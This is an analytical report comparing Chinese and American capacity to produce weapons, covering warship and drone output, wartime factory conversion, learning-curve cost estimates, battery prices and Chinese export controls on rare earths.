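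CSIS's *Murky Waters* claims that China could convert merchant production lines to naval work in wartime and rapidly build more warships, but gives no example of a yard doing so. One good example is Henry Kaiser's yard at Vancouver, Washington, which switched from cargo ships to small aircraft carriers during the Second World War and delivered fifty of them in about a year from July 1943. Steam turbines were so scarce that the carriers had older piston engines, which made them slow. Merchant yards can therefore add a lot to a navy, but their ships are likely to be simpler. The US Navy already has floating bases that General Dynamics adapted from an oil tanker design.

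### What the naval yards have produced

Counts of actual warships give much lower ratios. Military Times' *China built more than twice naval tonnage of US in 2024-25* (2026) reports figures compiled for the Euronaval trade show. Breaking Defense's *China’s nuclear submarine production rate surpasses that of US* (2026) reports a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The destroyer figures come from CSIS's *Unpacking China’s Naval Buildup*.

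| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships built 2022–23, tons | 202,520 | 245,703 | 0.8 |
| Warships built 2024–25, tons | 636,208 | 270,509 | 2.4 |
| Value of warships built 2024–25 | $43.5 billion | $26.8 billion | 1.6 |
| Nuclear submarines launched 2021–25 | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Destroyers in service, launched over about ten years | 23 | 11 | 2.1 |

One carrier adds 80,000 tons or more, so the jump between the first two rows is a reason to distrust any two-year figure. Over all four years, China built 1.6 times as much as the United States. Single-year figures are even less reliable. According to Armed Forces Press' *the numbers don't spin...and happy New Year to all* (2025), the US Navy commissioned just two warships in 2025, a small combat ship and a submarine, but expected two destroyers the following year.

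The 2024–25 total is also hard to reconcile with the growth of China's fleet, which Military Times doesn't mention. The fleet grew by 140,000 tons over those two years, from 1.3 million to 1.44 million. If China added 636,000 tons, it must have retired nearly half a million, more than a third of its fleet. The total more likely includes ships that had not yet entered service, or kinds of ship that the fleet count leaves out.

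America still has 3.11 million tons of warships. If both countries kept building at their 2024–25 rates and retired nothing, China would need about nine years to match US tonnage. CSIS attributes about 90 percent of the tonnage gap to American carriers and amphibious assault ships, so anyone who thinks missiles have made carriers obsolete would consider the fleets already close. The US fleet had about 9,900 vertical launch cells, the tubes that hold a warship's missiles, and China's had about 4,200. CSIS expected China to pass the US figure by 2027 if the trend continued.

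China could build more warships if it gave up merchant work, but estimates of the increase vary widely. If defence is 23 percent of CSSC's business and the company turned everything else over to warships, its naval output would rise by a factor of 4.3. China's merchant ship exports earned $43 billion in 2024, while the Euronaval figures imply about $22 billion of warships a year, so moving all the export work to the navy would triple naval output. The supertanker conversion by cost gives the lowest estimate, an increase of 60 to 85 percent. America has little merchant work to give up, because naval orders already provide about 95 percent of its shipbuilding revenue according to the Navy's slide, so the current ratio of 1.6 would rise to between 2.6 and 7.

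American destroyers and submarines now take an average of eight to nine years to build, up from five to six in the early 2000s, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Navy faces growing shipbuilding and fleet expansion challenge*. Chinese yards are faster, but a destroyer begun on the first day of a war would still not be ready for the first year or two. During that time, each side would be finishing ships already under construction and repairing damaged ones.

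China's merchant yards could help most with repairs. More than 50 Chinese dry docks are large enough for an aircraft carrier. The United States was short of repair capacity even in peacetime: in November 2022, 18 of its 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it, and one, USS Boise, had been sitting at the pier since 2017. CIMSEC, an American naval policy group, counts seven yards that build the US Navy's large warships. American yards were also short of workers, and Carlos Del Toro, then Navy secretary, complained in 2023 that with unemployment below 4 percent it was hard to find workers for a restaurant or a shipyard. China's state shipbuilder CSSC alone employs more than 200,000 people, though not all of them build ships.

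### Drones and robots

China's lead is much larger in small drones. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025. They don't give China's share, but China has 90 percent of the civilian market, so if all 16 million were civilian, it would have made about 14 million. If the total includes roughly 4 million drones from Ukraine and 2 million from Russia, 90 percent of the rest would be about 9 million.

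The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme was receiving about 4,000 drones a month in the summer of 2026, or 48,000 a year. China's civilian output is 190 to 290 times that. Like the ratio in the Navy's slide, this one is large partly because the American figure is so small. The programme is only one customer, and its restrictions on Chinese parts hold it back. Many of the Chinese drones are also camera drones, which would need explosives, better radios and trained pilots to be useful as weapons.

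Feldmann and Keselman's estimate of a billion armed drones a year is now widely repeated. RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary by Andreas Urbanski, repeats a figure of nearly a billion as "widely cited" without naming its source. Production on that scale would require China to multiply its present output by 70 to 110.

Denain and Rivière give good reason to doubt that this could happen within a year. They asked how many drones a year the world could be making at the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They thought 100 to 200 million was achievable and 300 to 500 million was ambitious. They wrote that a billion "still looks hard", mainly because the world would need so many more propellers. Their own projections aren't very reliable either. They extend current trends to about 312 million drones in 2031, but the 33-month doubling time they report would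 give only about 73 million.

Robots are a rougher guide to military output, because most of them will never be used in combat. The most useful count is of industrial robots, which weld, cut and assemble in factories. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that China installed 295,000 in 2024, more than all other countries combined. RUSI gives 32,200 for the United States, about a ninth as many. Chinese companies made 57 percent of the robots China used, up from about a quarter a decade earlier.

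China installed nine times as many robots as America, but that doesn't mean it makes nine times as many goods. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese companies have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases because they can collect subsidies on them. Chinese factories also had only 166 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea.

Chinese companies also sold close to 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, but the whole market was only about 16,000 robots. Humanoids still illustrate how a single part can limit output. Each needs about six planetary reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids, while the supply of servo motors would be enough for 4.5 million, so an estimate based on motors alone would be nine times too high.

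### How long conversion takes

Most of the capacity described so far is civilian, and turning it to military goods is called conversion. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months, or six to nine at best. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a comparable factory takes two years or more. Retooling an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months, about as long as building a new one in China.

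They also compared how fast production grew before and after sudden increases in demand. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubled every year. The last column extends the faster rate for two years:

| Case | Before | After | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 7.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 20 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 3.6 times |
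| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 22 times |
| World first-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.7 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 times |

The fastest growth came from industries that started small. American tank and rubber production began near zero, but rubber still took four years to become a large industry. The drone row's multiplier of 1.32 is hard to believe for military drones, because Ukraine's deliveries alone grew far faster in 2026. It is close to the growth of the whole drone market, so the row may include civilian models.

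If China's output of 9 to 14 million drones a year grew by the same multiples as world drone production and American fighter production, it would reach between 16 million and 110 million a year after two years of war. Even if it grew as fast as synthetic rubber production did, China would need about three years to reach a billion.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, is the most famous industrial conversion of the Second World War. In January 1941, Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, visited the California factory where Consolidated Aircraft was building the B-24 bomber largely by hand. That night he sketched a plant that would use car-making methods to build one bomber an hour. The Army at first wanted Ford to make only parts, but agreed later that year to let it build complete aircraft.

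| Date | Event | Months from the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| January 1941 | Sorensen sketches the plant | 0 |
| April 1941 | Construction begins | 3 |
| September 1942 | First bomber built entirely by Ford | 20 |
| December 1942 | 56 bombers completed | 23 |
| Spring 1944 | About one bomber an hour | 39 |

Finishing the building was easier than running the plant. A B-24 had hundreds of thousands of rivets and far more parts than a car, and few of Ford's workers had ever built an aircraft. The plant was nearly an hour's drive from Detroit, and the government was rationing petrol and tyres. In one month Ford hired 2,900 workers and lost 3,100. Employment peaked at about 42,000 in 1943.

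Ford also shaped its parts with hard steel dies, which were fast but expensive to alter, while the Army kept asking for changes as crews learned from combat. Many finished bombers had to fly to other centres to be modified. RUSI makes a similar point about modern car plants, whose owners tool them for models that last several years. In a contest where each side counters the other's weapons every few months, a converted factory could produce enormous numbers of a drone that the enemy had already learned to stop.

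Ford's Willow Run plant eventually delivered more than 8,600 B-24s, nearly half of all those built, counting the kits it made for other companies to assemble. But the plant did not reach its planned rate until more than three years after Sorensen's sketch, about a year before Germany surrendered.

A simple formula allows for the slow start. Let *L* be the months before the first unit, *r* the further months that output takes to climb steadily to its full monthly rate *Q*, and *T* the length of the war after the decision to convert. Once the plant has reached its full rate, total output is

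*Q* × (*T* − *L* − *r*/2).

Here is what that gives for a four-year war, with an assumed climb of six months for the modern plants:

| Plant | *L* | *r* | Months' worth of full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New factory in China | 9 | 6 | 36 |
| Retooled car plant in America | 8 | 6 | 37 |
| New factory in America | 24 | 6 | 21 |
| Willow Run | 20 | 19 | 18.5 |

China made about 31 million motor vehicles in 2024 and the United States about 10.5 million, so if both converted their car plants, China would have about three times as much converted capacity. China's speed in building factories gives it no further advantage as long as the United States has suitable car plants to retool.

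The figures for modern plants are probably optimistic. Ford's Louisville plant, one of the retooling cases, switched from petrol vehicles to electric ones, which is a much smaller change than switching from cars to bombers. Switching from cars to small drones may be no harder than switching to electric vehicles, but a missile also needs explosives and a rocket motor or jet engine, which no car plant can make.

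### Japanese and South Korean yards

The United States might be able to count on its allies' shipyards. Funaiole estimates that South Korea and Japan together produce about 38 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. Adding their output to America's reduces China's advantage in merchant shipbuilding from a factor of several hundred to about 1.4.

South Korea is a larger shipbuilder than Japan. CSIS lists Japan with 26 percent of world deliveries in 2023 and South Korea with 14, but it appears to have swapped the two countries, since the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States Must Improve Its Shipbuilding Capacity* gives South Korea 29 percent and Japan 17. Funaiole describes South Korean yards as extraordinarily efficient, with highly trained workers and a lot of automation. The South Korean company Hanwha bought a shipyard in Philadelphia in 2024 and has announced a $5 billion expansion.

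The allies have done much less to close the gap in warships. China built 115 to 125 between 2020 and 2025, while the United States, Japan and South Korea together added 46 to 51, according to Marins (2025), in *The inexorable rise of the Chinese navy*. China therefore built 2.3 to 2.7 times as many. These figures are a columnist's count of hulls, which treats a small corvette the same as a carrier, so they exaggerate China's lead if China builds more small ships.

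American law also restricts the Navy from building ships abroad, although the president can waive it for national security. The larger doubt is whether Japan and South Korea would join the war. If they stayed neutral, they might refuse to build or even repair American warships. If they joined, their yards would be much closer to China's missiles than American yards are. Allied capacity therefore deserves some weight, but counting all of it means assuming that the president would waive the law and that both countries would join the war.

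### Engines, chips and quality

China has long had trouble with marine engines. Erickson (2019), in *Chinese Shipbuilding and Seapower*, listed propulsion and electronics among the remaining weaknesses of its warships. The navy's main class of destroyer, the Type 052D, uses German-designed diesel engines. Funaiole testified that French and German companies had sold hundreds of engines directly for Chinese frigates and destroyers, but the arms-transfer records he cites list 210 engines that China produced under licence. The difference matters because a blockade can stop deliveries from Germany but not production in China.

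Jet engines are harder to make. Their turbine blades have to keep their shape in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. China used Russian engines in its early J-20 stealth fighters and has since replaced them with its own. Outside analysts estimate that China builds a little over 100 J-20s a year, while Lockheed Martin delivered a record 191 F-35s in 2025. Some of those F-35s had been in storage and many went to allies, and China builds several other fighters too. Even so, China's larger industrial base has helped it less in combat aircraft than in any other class.

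Advanced chips constrain output less than they might seem to, because missiles and drones mostly use older kinds of chip, which China makes in very large quantities. A shortage of the best chips therefore affects America's design lead more than it limits Chinese production.

Only weapons that don't work at all should be subtracted from the production count. The lethality ratio already allows for a Chinese weapon being less capable than its American equivalent, so subtracting less capable weapons too would count the same problem twice. For example, China's nuclear submarines are thought to be noisier, and so easier to find, which reduces how effective each one is but not how many there are. That judgement rests on a 2009 US Navy report, as Breaking Defense points out, so it may be out of date.

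There are signs that some Chinese weapons wouldn't work as intended. In 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Hu Wenming, a former chairman of CSSC, to 13 years in prison for corruption. In 2024 American officials said that a new Chinese submarine had sunk beside its pier in Wuhan. Corruption on that scale usually raises costs and can hide poor work, but nobody outside China knows how many weapons are defective because of it. The United States has also had faults in its new drones and long delays to its ships.

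### Choosing a measure

The ratio of Chinese to American capacity depends overwhelmingly on what one counts:

| Measure | China ÷ United States |
|---|---|
| Merchant shipbuilding, Navy slide | 232 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 9 |
| Electricity generating capacity added, 2024 | 8 |
| Motor vehicles made, 2024 | 3 |
| Gross manufacturing output, 2020 | 2.9 |
| Warships built 2024–25, by tonnage | 2.4 |
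| Warships built 2022–25, by tonnage | 1.6 |
| Manufacturing value added | about 1.6 |
| Nuclear submarines launched 2021–25 | 1.4 |

The electricity row uses RUSI's figures for capacity added, which are 429 gigawatts in China and 51 in the United States. This overstates the difference in usable power, because most of China's additions were solar and wind. The robot and electricity figures also both count additions rather than totals, and a fast-growing country looks larger by its additions than by its total.

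Manufacturing value added is the value factories add to the materials and parts they buy. It avoids the double counting that inflates Tobin's figures for gross output, and it cuts China's measured lead nearly in half. But it understates China's output, because the figures convert Chinese prices into dollars at market exchange rates, and a Chinese factory often makes more for each dollar than an American one. China's true volume of output is therefore more than 1.6 times that of the United States. For a war that drew on the whole economy, two to three times is a sensible estimate.

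That average hides most of what matters, so the estimate has to go class by class. These are ranges for how many weapons China could build for each one that America builds, without counting allies:

| Class | Early in a war | After two to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear submarines | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
| Combat aircraft | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
| Major surface warships | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 to 7 |
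| Missiles and large attack drones | 1.5 to 4 | 2 to 9 |
| Small drones | 20 to 300 | 4 to 50 |

The later figures for surface warships assume that China gives up most of its merchant shipbuilding and finds enough engines, weapons and workers for the warships. Because warships take so long to build, these figures probably apply only near the end of that period or later. The ratio for small drones falls because America makes so few now. If America made 2 to 4 million a year, as Ukraine did with far less industry, China's 16 to 110 million would be a smaller multiple of American output than it is now.

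An offset of two to three would roughly cancel China's early lead in surface warships, but it would make almost no difference in small drones. Missiles and large attack drones matter most over the distances of the Pacific, but their row in the table is the least certain. No public count covers both countries, so the range runs from the ratio of their manufacturing value added to the ratio of their industrial robots.

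## Comparing what each side pays per unit

A country with more factories can build more weapons and usually pays less for each one. How much less depends on how quickly unit costs fall as output grows, and on whether the higher-cost side can bring its own costs down to the same level without building as much.

### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the standard rule in 1936. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, explains that Wright found the labour, materials and overheads in each aircraft all fell as total production rose. Wright's law is usually written

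cost of unit number *n* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵇ

where *C* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how fast costs fall. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, or 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. Wright himself worked with the average cost of everything built so far, as Ahern and Ritschel (2025) point out, but for large outputs the two versions give the same ratio between a big producer and a small one.

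Suppose the leader's weapon costs *k* times as much as the rival's. On equal budgets, the rival gets *k* weapons for each one the leader buys. Under the square law the two sides are then evenly matched if the leader's lethality ratio is *k*². Here is what a rival gains from ten times the leader's cumulative output, if both started from the same first-unit cost:

| Learning rate | Rival's unit cost, as a share of the leader's | Cost ratio *k* | Lethality ratio it offsets |
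|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 70% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 48% | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 31% | 3.3 | 10.7 |

In one-on-one duels the cost ratio counts only once, so a *k* of 2.1 offsets a lethality ratio of 2.1.

If the leader spends *s* times as much on the weapon as the rival does, the rival's advantage in numbers falls from *k* to *k*/*s*. The United States spends more on defence than China by most estimates, and it could cancel a twofold cost disadvantage in any one weapon by spending twice as much on it as China does.

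### How much of the saving comes from experience

Wright's law does not prove that building more makes a weapon cheaper. According to Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012), Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve and offered three different explanations for it.

The Liberty ships show why it matters what makes unit costs fall. American yards built more than 2,700 of these standard cargo ships during the Second World War, and the labour needed for each one fell steeply. Economists long credited workers and managers who had got better at a repeated job. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of the yards' investment in equipment, and including them changed his estimate of the learning rate. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe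 his result as showing that most of the improvement came from the extra equipment. Thompson also found that some of the yards' gains came at the expense of quality. Some of the welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two.

This is fairly good news for a design leader with fewer factories, because it can buy cranes and welding machines without first building a thousand ships.

Time is another confound. Costs tend to fall every year as materials, tools and management improve across the economy. In most industries cumulative output also rises every year, so it is hard to separate its effect on costs from that of general improvement. Causation can also run the other way, since a product that gets cheaper for some other reason will sell more.

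Lafond and colleagues used the Second World War as a natural experiment because it largely removes both problems. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, with little regard to price, and orders rose and then fell instead of growing steadily over time. Ford's output of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the next spring, yet the hours of work per car kept falling.

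Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data. Before they allowed for time, the labour data gave Wright's familiar 20 percent. Afterwards the learning rates were lower. The last column below applies each rate to a rival with 100 times the leader's output:

| Data | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time | Cost ratio at 100 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
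| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% | 2.7 |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Prices in War Department contracts | 7% | 54% | 1.6 |

Hegseth testified in June 2025 that China makes more than 100 commercial drones for every American one, according to DroneXL's *Pentagon DOGE Unit Seizes Control of Drone Program* (2025). That ratio is for current output, and the cumulative ratio may differ. If it were also 100, a learning rate of 20 percent would put the American unit cost at 4.4 times the Chinese.

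The lower rates are probably more accurate for most weapons, at least those whose cost is mostly materials and bought-in parts. The labour data come mainly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast, and labour is only part of a weapon's cost. The contract-price figures are the least reliable, because the effect of experience disappeared in one of the checks. The share of the fall in costs that is due to time also matters, because if costs fall at the same rate for both countries, the ratio between them stays the same.

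### What happens when production slows

Benkard studied the labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The first 112 followed Wright's law with a learning rate of 30 percent, and the 112th took about 226,000 hours, a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours per aircraft rose, contrary to Wright's law.

He attributes this to the company losing production experience. Output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and when Lockheed laid people off, it often couldn't get the same workers back. In the best-fitting model, the company loses 4 percent of its experience each month, which leaves 61 percent after a year. On those estimates, halting production for a year would raise the labour needed to build the next aircraft by around 40 percent, which should worry any government that buys missiles in bursts.

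Forgetting also limits how much an old lead is worth. If a plant loses 4 percent of its experience a month, its experience levels off at about 25 months' worth of output, because at that level it loses as much each month as it gains. A country that had made drones for decades would have little cost advantage over one that had matched its output for the past four or five years.

Other factories may lose know-how much more slowly than Lockheed did. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that forgetting in the wartime shipyards was far smaller than earlier studies had reported, and possibly zero. A drone assembly line probably loses know-how more slowly than Lockheed did, because airliner workers repeat some tasks only rarely.

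### Small drones

The Pentagon's first Drone Dominance order was for drones at $5,000 each. Ukraine pays $500 to $1,500 for comparable ones, according to Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written site relaying a Breaking Defense report. That makes the American drones 3.3 to 10 times as expensive.

Ukrainian drones are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese ones because they rely on mass-produced Chinese parts. Low Ukrainian wages explain some of the cost difference, and the drones described as "comparable" may not be closely matched, which could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. The gap may also be closing. Roblin thinks American companies are proving able to build such drones at costs approaching those in Russia and Ukraine, although he gives no prices.

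Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War seeks industry input* reports that the Pentagon originally planned for the price to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as total production rose from 30,000 to about 340,000, which implies a learning rate of 20 percent, the same as Wright's figure. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* reports that the target was about $3,000 by June 2026, which implies a rate of 14 to 17 percent, depending on how many drones the Pentagon buys. Both rates are based on price targets that the Pentagon hopes to reach. If it reaches either target and Ukrainian prices don't change, American drones will still cost 1.5 to 6 times as much as Ukrainian ones.

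Larger drones matter more in the Pacific, but comparable Chinese prices are hard to find. *Pentagon Offers Up to $500 Million for Cheap Long-Range Strike Drones* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Pentagon contest announced in November 2026 caps the price at $250,000 for drones that fly at least 600 nautical miles and $130,000 for a shorter-range class. The judges will rank entries by "cost per effect", which includes the launcher, ground station and software. This is a better measure than the price of the aircraft, since a $130,000 drone that succeeds half the time costs $260,000 per success. A comparison that uses cost per effect should leave the success rate out of the lethality ratio, or the same difference will count twice.

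### Batteries

Batteries have much better price data, and drones need them. The research firm BloombergNEF surveys the average price of a lithium-ion pack each year. Its 2026 figures appear in Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, and the 2022 ratio comes from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026):

| Year | China, per kilowatt-hour | North America, per kilowatt-hour | Ratio |
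|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | 1.25 |
| 2025 | $84 | about $121 | 1.44 |
| 2026 | $88 | $145 | 1.65 |

Some of this gap comes from tariffs and battery chemistry rather than efficiency. Kothari attributes the latest American increase to tariffs and more local production, and a tariff raises what the buyer pays without using more labour or materials. China also uses more lithium iron phosphate batteries, which cost over 40 percent less than the main alternative but store less energy for their weight. This makes them a poor choice for drones, which have to lift their batteries.

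Chinese prices may also be below cost. The IEA reports that many makers of cathode material, a battery's most expensive ingredient, have been selling at a loss since 2023. But the material makes up 25 to 30 percent of the cost of a lithium iron phosphate cell, so a 20 percent rise in its price would add only 5 or 6 percent to the cell's cost. American prices depend on public money too. LG Energy Solution, a Korean company with large American plants, would have lost about $650 million in 2024 without US tax credits.

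China has about twelve times as much battery manufacturing capacity as the United States. If capacity is a fair guide to experience, American batteries would cost 2.2 times as much as Chinese ones at a learning rate of 20 percent, and 1.5 times as much at a rate of 10 percent. The actual cost ratios fit a rate of 10 to 13 percent, so Wright's 20 percent looks too high here as well.

### What could change the gap

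Frequent redesign threatens a large producer's advantage. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, only about 70 percent of its experience carried over, even though the same plants built both versions. At Benkard's learning rates, that loss of experience means 25 to 30 percent more labour at the changeover.

But redesign hurts both sides. If both restart from zero and China then builds ten times as fast, it soon has ten times the experience with the new version, and the cost ratio returns to where it was. Redesign shrinks the ratio only if China has to redesign more often than the leader, or if much of China's advantage comes from past output at a rate it no longer matches. A leader whose AI kept forcing China to change its weapons could shrink the ratio, provided the leader didn't have to keep changing its own.

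The Pentagon holds drone contests every six months, which encourages frequent redesign. Two of the three companies that had completed their first orders by late August appear to have failed to make the leaderboards in the second contest, based on the results in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Their production experience may be wasted. But officials called the new winners' drones cheaper and more capable, so competition may matter more than keeping the same manufacturers while output is this small.

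New designs also tend to cost more than the ones they replace. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* revisits a 1979 finding by Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official, that the unit cost of new American fighters rises about tenfold every twenty years. On equal budgets, a fighter that costs ten times as much as its opponent must be 100 times as lethal to fight evenly under the square law. The Air Force hopes to escape this cost trend with uncrewed aircraft at $25 million to $30 million each, against an estimated $300 million for a new crewed fighter, but a predecessor of that programme aimed for $3 million. If better AI mainly leads designers to add features, the design lead could raise unit costs further.

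The high-cost side can also draw on the experience of foreign manufacturers. Several Ukrainian drone companies have agreed to set up American factories, and Korean and Japanese firms already make most of America's batteries. But transferring that experience is difficult. The IEA finds that most battery plants take more than five years to approach full output, and that even experienced companies are slower in countries without enough specialist workers and equipment makers.

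The American restrictions on Chinese components raise what the United States pays per unit, because in effect it has to start again near the top of the cost curve for motors, batteries and other parts. Dropping the restrictions would save money in peacetime, but it wouldn't help much in a war with China, when the parts would probably stop coming.

Materials limit how far costs can fall. Suppose they make up 40 percent of a weapon's cost and both sides pay the same for them. Ten times the output at a 20 percent learning rate would then cut the total cost to 69 percent instead of 48, and the lethality ratio that this cost reduction offsets would drop from 4.4 to 2.1. Cheaper substitutes can lower this limit. BloombergNEF (2025) reports that battery prices fell in 2025 although metal prices rose, partly because manufacturers switched to a cheaper chemistry. AI might be good at finding such substitutes.

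AI might also help the leader learn more from each unit built, for instance by finding patterns in test data that engineers miss. Learning ten times as much per unit would cancel a tenfold disadvantage in output. A higher learning rate would help even more. Suppose the rival has built 10 million drones with a learning rate of 20 percent. If both sides started from the same first-unit cost, a leader that had built only 100,000 could match the rival's costs with a learning rate of about 27 percent. There is no evidence yet that AI can speed up learning this way for weapons, and Chinese factories would be using AI too.

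### How much cheaper Chinese weapons are likely to be

The best available comparison for large warships is between aircraft carriers. The first Ford-class carrier cost about $13 billion and displaces about 100,000 tons. If the unofficial estimates for China's Fujian are right, the American ship cost 1.3 to 1.7 times as much per ton. Some of the extra money paid for nuclear reactors, which the Fujian doesn't have.

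These are reasonable ranges for the American cost of a weapon divided by the Chinese cost:

| Class | Range | Most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | 1.5 to 6 | 2 to 4 |
| Missiles and large attack drones | 1.2 to 3 | 1.5 to 2 |
| Warships and combat aircraft | 1 to 2 | 1.3 to 1.7 |

The middle row is mostly inference from batteries and wartime learning rates. The earlier estimates of how many weapons China could build for each American one should not be multiplied by any of these ratios, because those estimates are already in weapons rather than money. The cost ratio matters when budgets limit production, as they usually do in peacetime, and the capacity ratio matters when factories limit it.

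Across all classes, the leader plausibly pays 1.2 to 4 times as much per unit as its rival, most likely 1.5 to 2.5 times. If both sides have equal budgets and the square law holds, the leader's units would need to be 2.3 to 6.3 times as lethal to offset the most likely price difference.

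## Checking which inputs each side buys from the other

The estimates of capacity and cost so far assume that factories can get their materials and parts. In a war, China and the United States would stop selling to each other, and a missile that lacks one magnet can't steer however good its design is. How long production lasts after a cut-off depends on how much of the input the factories hold and how much they can buy elsewhere:

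months of full output = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply from elsewhere).

If other suppliers cover all the use, the stock never runs out. Otherwise output eventually falls to whatever those suppliers can support. Here is how long a stock equal to twelve months of peacetime use would last:

| Weapons output | Supply from elsewhere, as a share of peacetime use | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime rate | 0 | 12 |
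| Peacetime rate | 50% | 24 |
| Three times the peacetime rate | 0 | 4 |
| Three times the peacetime rate | 50% | 4.8 |

A country that mobilises therefore uses up its stocks much faster. But if AI halved the amount of a metal in each missile, the stock of that metal would last at least twice as long.

### From ore to missile fin

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals, and one of their main military uses is in permanent magnets. Many guided missiles steer with fin actuators, whose electric motors turn small fins in flight. The motors need magnets that stay strong when hot, and samarium-cobalt magnets do this best, according to the U.S. Army's *An elemental issue*. NDU Press (2023) lists the Tomahawk cruise missile and the JDAM bomb among the weapons with rare earth magnets in their actuators.

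A samarium magnet begins as ore containing a mixture of rare earths. The mine crushes the ore and concentrates the useful minerals. A separation plant then splits the mixture into individual oxides, which can take hundreds of chemical stages because the metals are so alike. Another plant turns the samarium oxide into metal and melts it with cobalt. A magnet maker grinds the alloy to powder, presses it into blocks and sinters them (heats them until the grains fuse). Workers cut the blocks to shape, and the actuator maker builds them into motors.

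China's share of world output rises along the chain:

| Stage | China's share |
|---|---|
| Mining | 60% in 2024 |
| Separation | 91% in 2024, 85% in 2025 |
| Metal | about 91%, counted together with separation |
| Sintered magnets | 94% in 2024 |
| Actuators | no published figure |

The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* gives the 2024 shares. Its *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) gives the lower figure for 2025 and attributes the decline to new American projects and higher Malaysian output. The figure for metal comes from Sanderson's chapter, in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

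These shares mostly describe the more common neodymium magnets, and dependence on China has been even greater for samarium. Aviation Week's *Debrief* reports that the US Geological Survey recently ranked samarium as the most vulnerable critical mineral. TechSpot describes one attempt to bypass China. An old stock of samarium from the chemical company Solvay went to Britain for Less Common Metals to turn into metal. Other companies will press the alloy into blocks, and American factories will cut the magnets. Sanderson calls Less Common Metals the only rare earth metal producer outside Asia, so a fire at one British plant could halt the whole supply route.

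New mines alone won't solve the problem, because the production stage with the least capacity limits output. The IEA estimates that existing and announced projects outside China could mine more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035 but refine less than 40,000. Planned production of metals, alloys and magnets would use only about 18,000 tonnes.

### What China has restricted

China has used its control of these materials repeatedly since 2023, most often against the United States:

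| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | Export restrictions on gallium and germanium, for all countries |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, and on all dual-use goods for its military |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences required for seven medium and heavy rare earths and magnets containing them |
| 9 October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, on equipment, and on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths |
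| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the October controls and of the US mineral ban |
| January 2026 | Ban on dual-use goods for Japan's military |
| 9 November 2026 | Suspension of the October controls extended to 10 January 2027 |
| 24 November 2026 | Suspension of the US mineral ban extended to 27 January 2027 |

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. The 2023 date comes from the Aerospace Corporation (2024). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) report the two extensions.

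China renewed both suspensions of its export controls in November 2026, but only for two months, while it negotiated with Washington over trade. Neither suspension helps American weapons makers, because the ban on sales to US military users has stayed in force since December 2024, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, made the same point in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China also never suspended the April 2025 licence requirements, which cover samarium, dysprosium and yttrium.

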